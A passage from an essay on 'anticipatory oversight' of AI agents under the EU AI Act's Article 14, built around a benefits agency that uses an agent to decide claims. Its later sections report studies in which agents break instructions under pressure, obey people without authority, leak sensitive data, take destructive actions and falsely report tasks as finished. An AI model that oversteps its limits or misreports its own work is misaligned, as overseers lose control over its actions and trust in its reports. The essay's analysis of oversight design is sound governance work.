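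Articulability matches point (c) less closely, because point (c) concerns what a person can understand from the system, not what they can convey to it. A written agenda helps by giving the official something to compare a refusal with. A record of the facts behind the refusal would usually help more, but that belongs under inspectability.

The match is weakest for point (d), which requires that overseers be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Modifiability lets an official change how the agent handles future claims, but if the agent has already wrongly refused a family's claim, improving its agenda doesn't restore the payment. Baum and Laux themselves hold that limits set in advance affect the process and cannot change an individual decision.

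An agenda can reserve whole classes of claims for officials, such as all those that depend on a medical judgement. This is a decision not to use the system, made before any harm occurs. But it covers only anticipated situations, and "any particular situation" also includes unforeseen ones. Escalation triggers have the same limit, because they alert officials only to claims that meet a condition set in advance.

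When a trigger brings in an official, the official oversees the agent in real time, which is a different form of oversight from setting limits in advance. The match with point (d) depends on the powers officials have under that other form. To satisfy point (d), the agency would also have to let officials open any claim, with or without a trigger, and change the result.

Point (e) raises a similar problem because it requires that people be able to intervene in the system or stop it. A tripwire that halts the agent when refusals double may work faster than any official, but it doesn't give people that ability. So the agent also needs a stop button, which is a small addition. The agenda can make the button safer by specifying in advance what the agent should do when someone presses it.

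An agenda alone therefore doesn't give overseers everything in Article 14(4), but an agenda combined with a power to override and a stop button could. Unlike those two, an agenda can also prevent harm from actions too fast for anyone to stop. Recital 73 of the Act already calls, where appropriate, for built-in limits that the system cannot override.

### Objections to the approach

Baum and Laux name three features that together distinguish anticipatory oversight from design, which also restricts what a system will later do. The person sets limits on a process that is already in service, does so for a particular place of use, and can revise them after seeing how the system behaves. By this standard, an agency that chooses its settings at installation and never revisits them has configured a product without overseeing it.

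It is harder to separate anticipatory oversight from risk management, which Article 9 of the Act already requires providers to carry out continuously throughout a system's life. Under Article 14, human oversight matters particularly for risks that remain after other safeguards have been applied. If a limit on the agent is one of those safeguards, it seems wrong to also count it as oversight of the remaining risks. The best answer is to distinguish the limit from the person responsible for it. A spending cap is a safeguard, and oversight is the work of the official who checks whether the cap still works and has the authority to change it.

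Baum and colleagues concede that documented agendas and regular inspections can become "oversight theatre", which satisfies an auditor without changing the agent's conduct. They think articulability, inspectability and strict answerability make this pretence easier to identify but don't rule it out. Following the tracking condition, an agency could test for it by removing one consideration from a copy of the agenda and running the agent with each version on the same hundred test claims. If the agent decides every claim the same way under both versions, although some decisions should depend on that consideration, the text isn't controlling the agent.

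To do the job properly, someone needs time to read records regularly, revise the text and keep it consistent. Baum and colleagues expect oversight to fail if an organisation leaves this to one unsupported person. Using an agent therefore saves less than it first appears to.

People can only set limits for what they can imagine. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports that developers' instructions depended on failures they had imagined or already met. Baum and colleagues don't expect a complete agenda, and rely on triggers that return unfamiliar or uncertain cases to a person. But such a trigger works only if the system can recognise that a case is unfamiliar. An agent that overlooks the line about eviction in a claimant's letter, for example, won't hand the case back. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues in which language models did well on tidy ethical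 examples but struggled to pick out what mattered morally from irrelevant detail. Newer models may do better.

Writing an agenda could also give a deployer much heavier legal duties. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agenda could count as such a modification. Under the Act's definition, that depends partly on whether the provider foresaw the change in its original assessment. A provider can therefore lower the risk for its customers by assessing a range of possible agendas in advance and stating in the instructions what deployers may set.

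The purposes in an agenda carry more legal risk than the limits. If an agency buys a general office agent that is not high-risk and instructs it to decide benefits claims, the agency gives it a new, high-risk purpose. Under Article 25, that can make the agency the provider, even if the agency never changes the software.

### Whether agents keep to their limits

An agenda controls an agent only as far as the agent follows it, and studies from 2026 suggest that agents often don't. Software developers commonly put standing instructions for coding agents in a text file that the agent loads at the start of each session. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which agents complied with individual instructions about 80% to 86% of the time. At those rates, if failures were independent, an agent given ten instructions would follow all of them only about 10% to 21% of the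 time. Many of these instructions may concern minor coding practices, so the figures don't show how often agents would break a serious prohibition.

The wording of the limits makes a large difference. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes a test in which an agent contacted people on behalf of a small company. Only 14 people were eligible, but when the researchers replaced the explicit constraints with a vague statement of purpose, the agent contacted up to 220 people, 131 of whom had given no demonstrable consent. In one version, it followed the rule on consent but not the one on which category of people to contact. The paper concludes that the same agent, given the same instructions, could break different rules at two firms because their records differ. An agency therefore can't rely on another agency's tests.

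This comparison used the same model throughout, so it can't show that the choice of model is unimportant, even though the paper's subtitle attributes compliance to deployment practice rather than to the model. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants for a company, each with a regulation to follow, and found that compliance rates differed by 46 percentage points between models under identical conditions. Some models treated the regulation as binding however it was worded, while others broke it more readily when the penalty was low or the wording was not a command.

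Pressure also weakened compliance. Across the twelve models, financial incentives, demands from managers, pressure from employees and information about how peers had fared each led to large failures. The benefits agency could see similar failures if a manager told the agent to clear a backlog by Friday. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that putting a rule in the agent's instructions is not enough alone.

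A principal who checks an agenda against the agent's own reports may miss such failures if the reports are wrong. Baum and colleagues cite a test of working agents by Shapira and colleagues, who recorded eleven kinds of failure. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions. Some also reported that they had completed a task when they hadn't.

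The evidence is least favourable to an agenda's considerations, the part that most distinguishes it from an ordinary list of permissions. An agency can enforce a boundary from outside, for instance by giving the agent no access to the function that refuses medical claims. But it can't enforce a consideration such as "delay does more harm to a claimant without savings" that way, because applying the consideration depends on how the agent weighs each case.

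Baum and colleagues think current systems probably don't meet their three demands in full. If anticipatory oversight is necessary for high-risk agents and a system can't support it, they would postpone deployment rather than lower the standard. They don't claim that going ahead would always break the law, since Article 14 ties oversight to each system's risks, autonomy and context. Instead of waiting, the agency could let the agent collect documents and grant simple claims within limits that other software enforces. An official would handle every refusal until tests on the agency's own files show that the agent keeps to the agenda.
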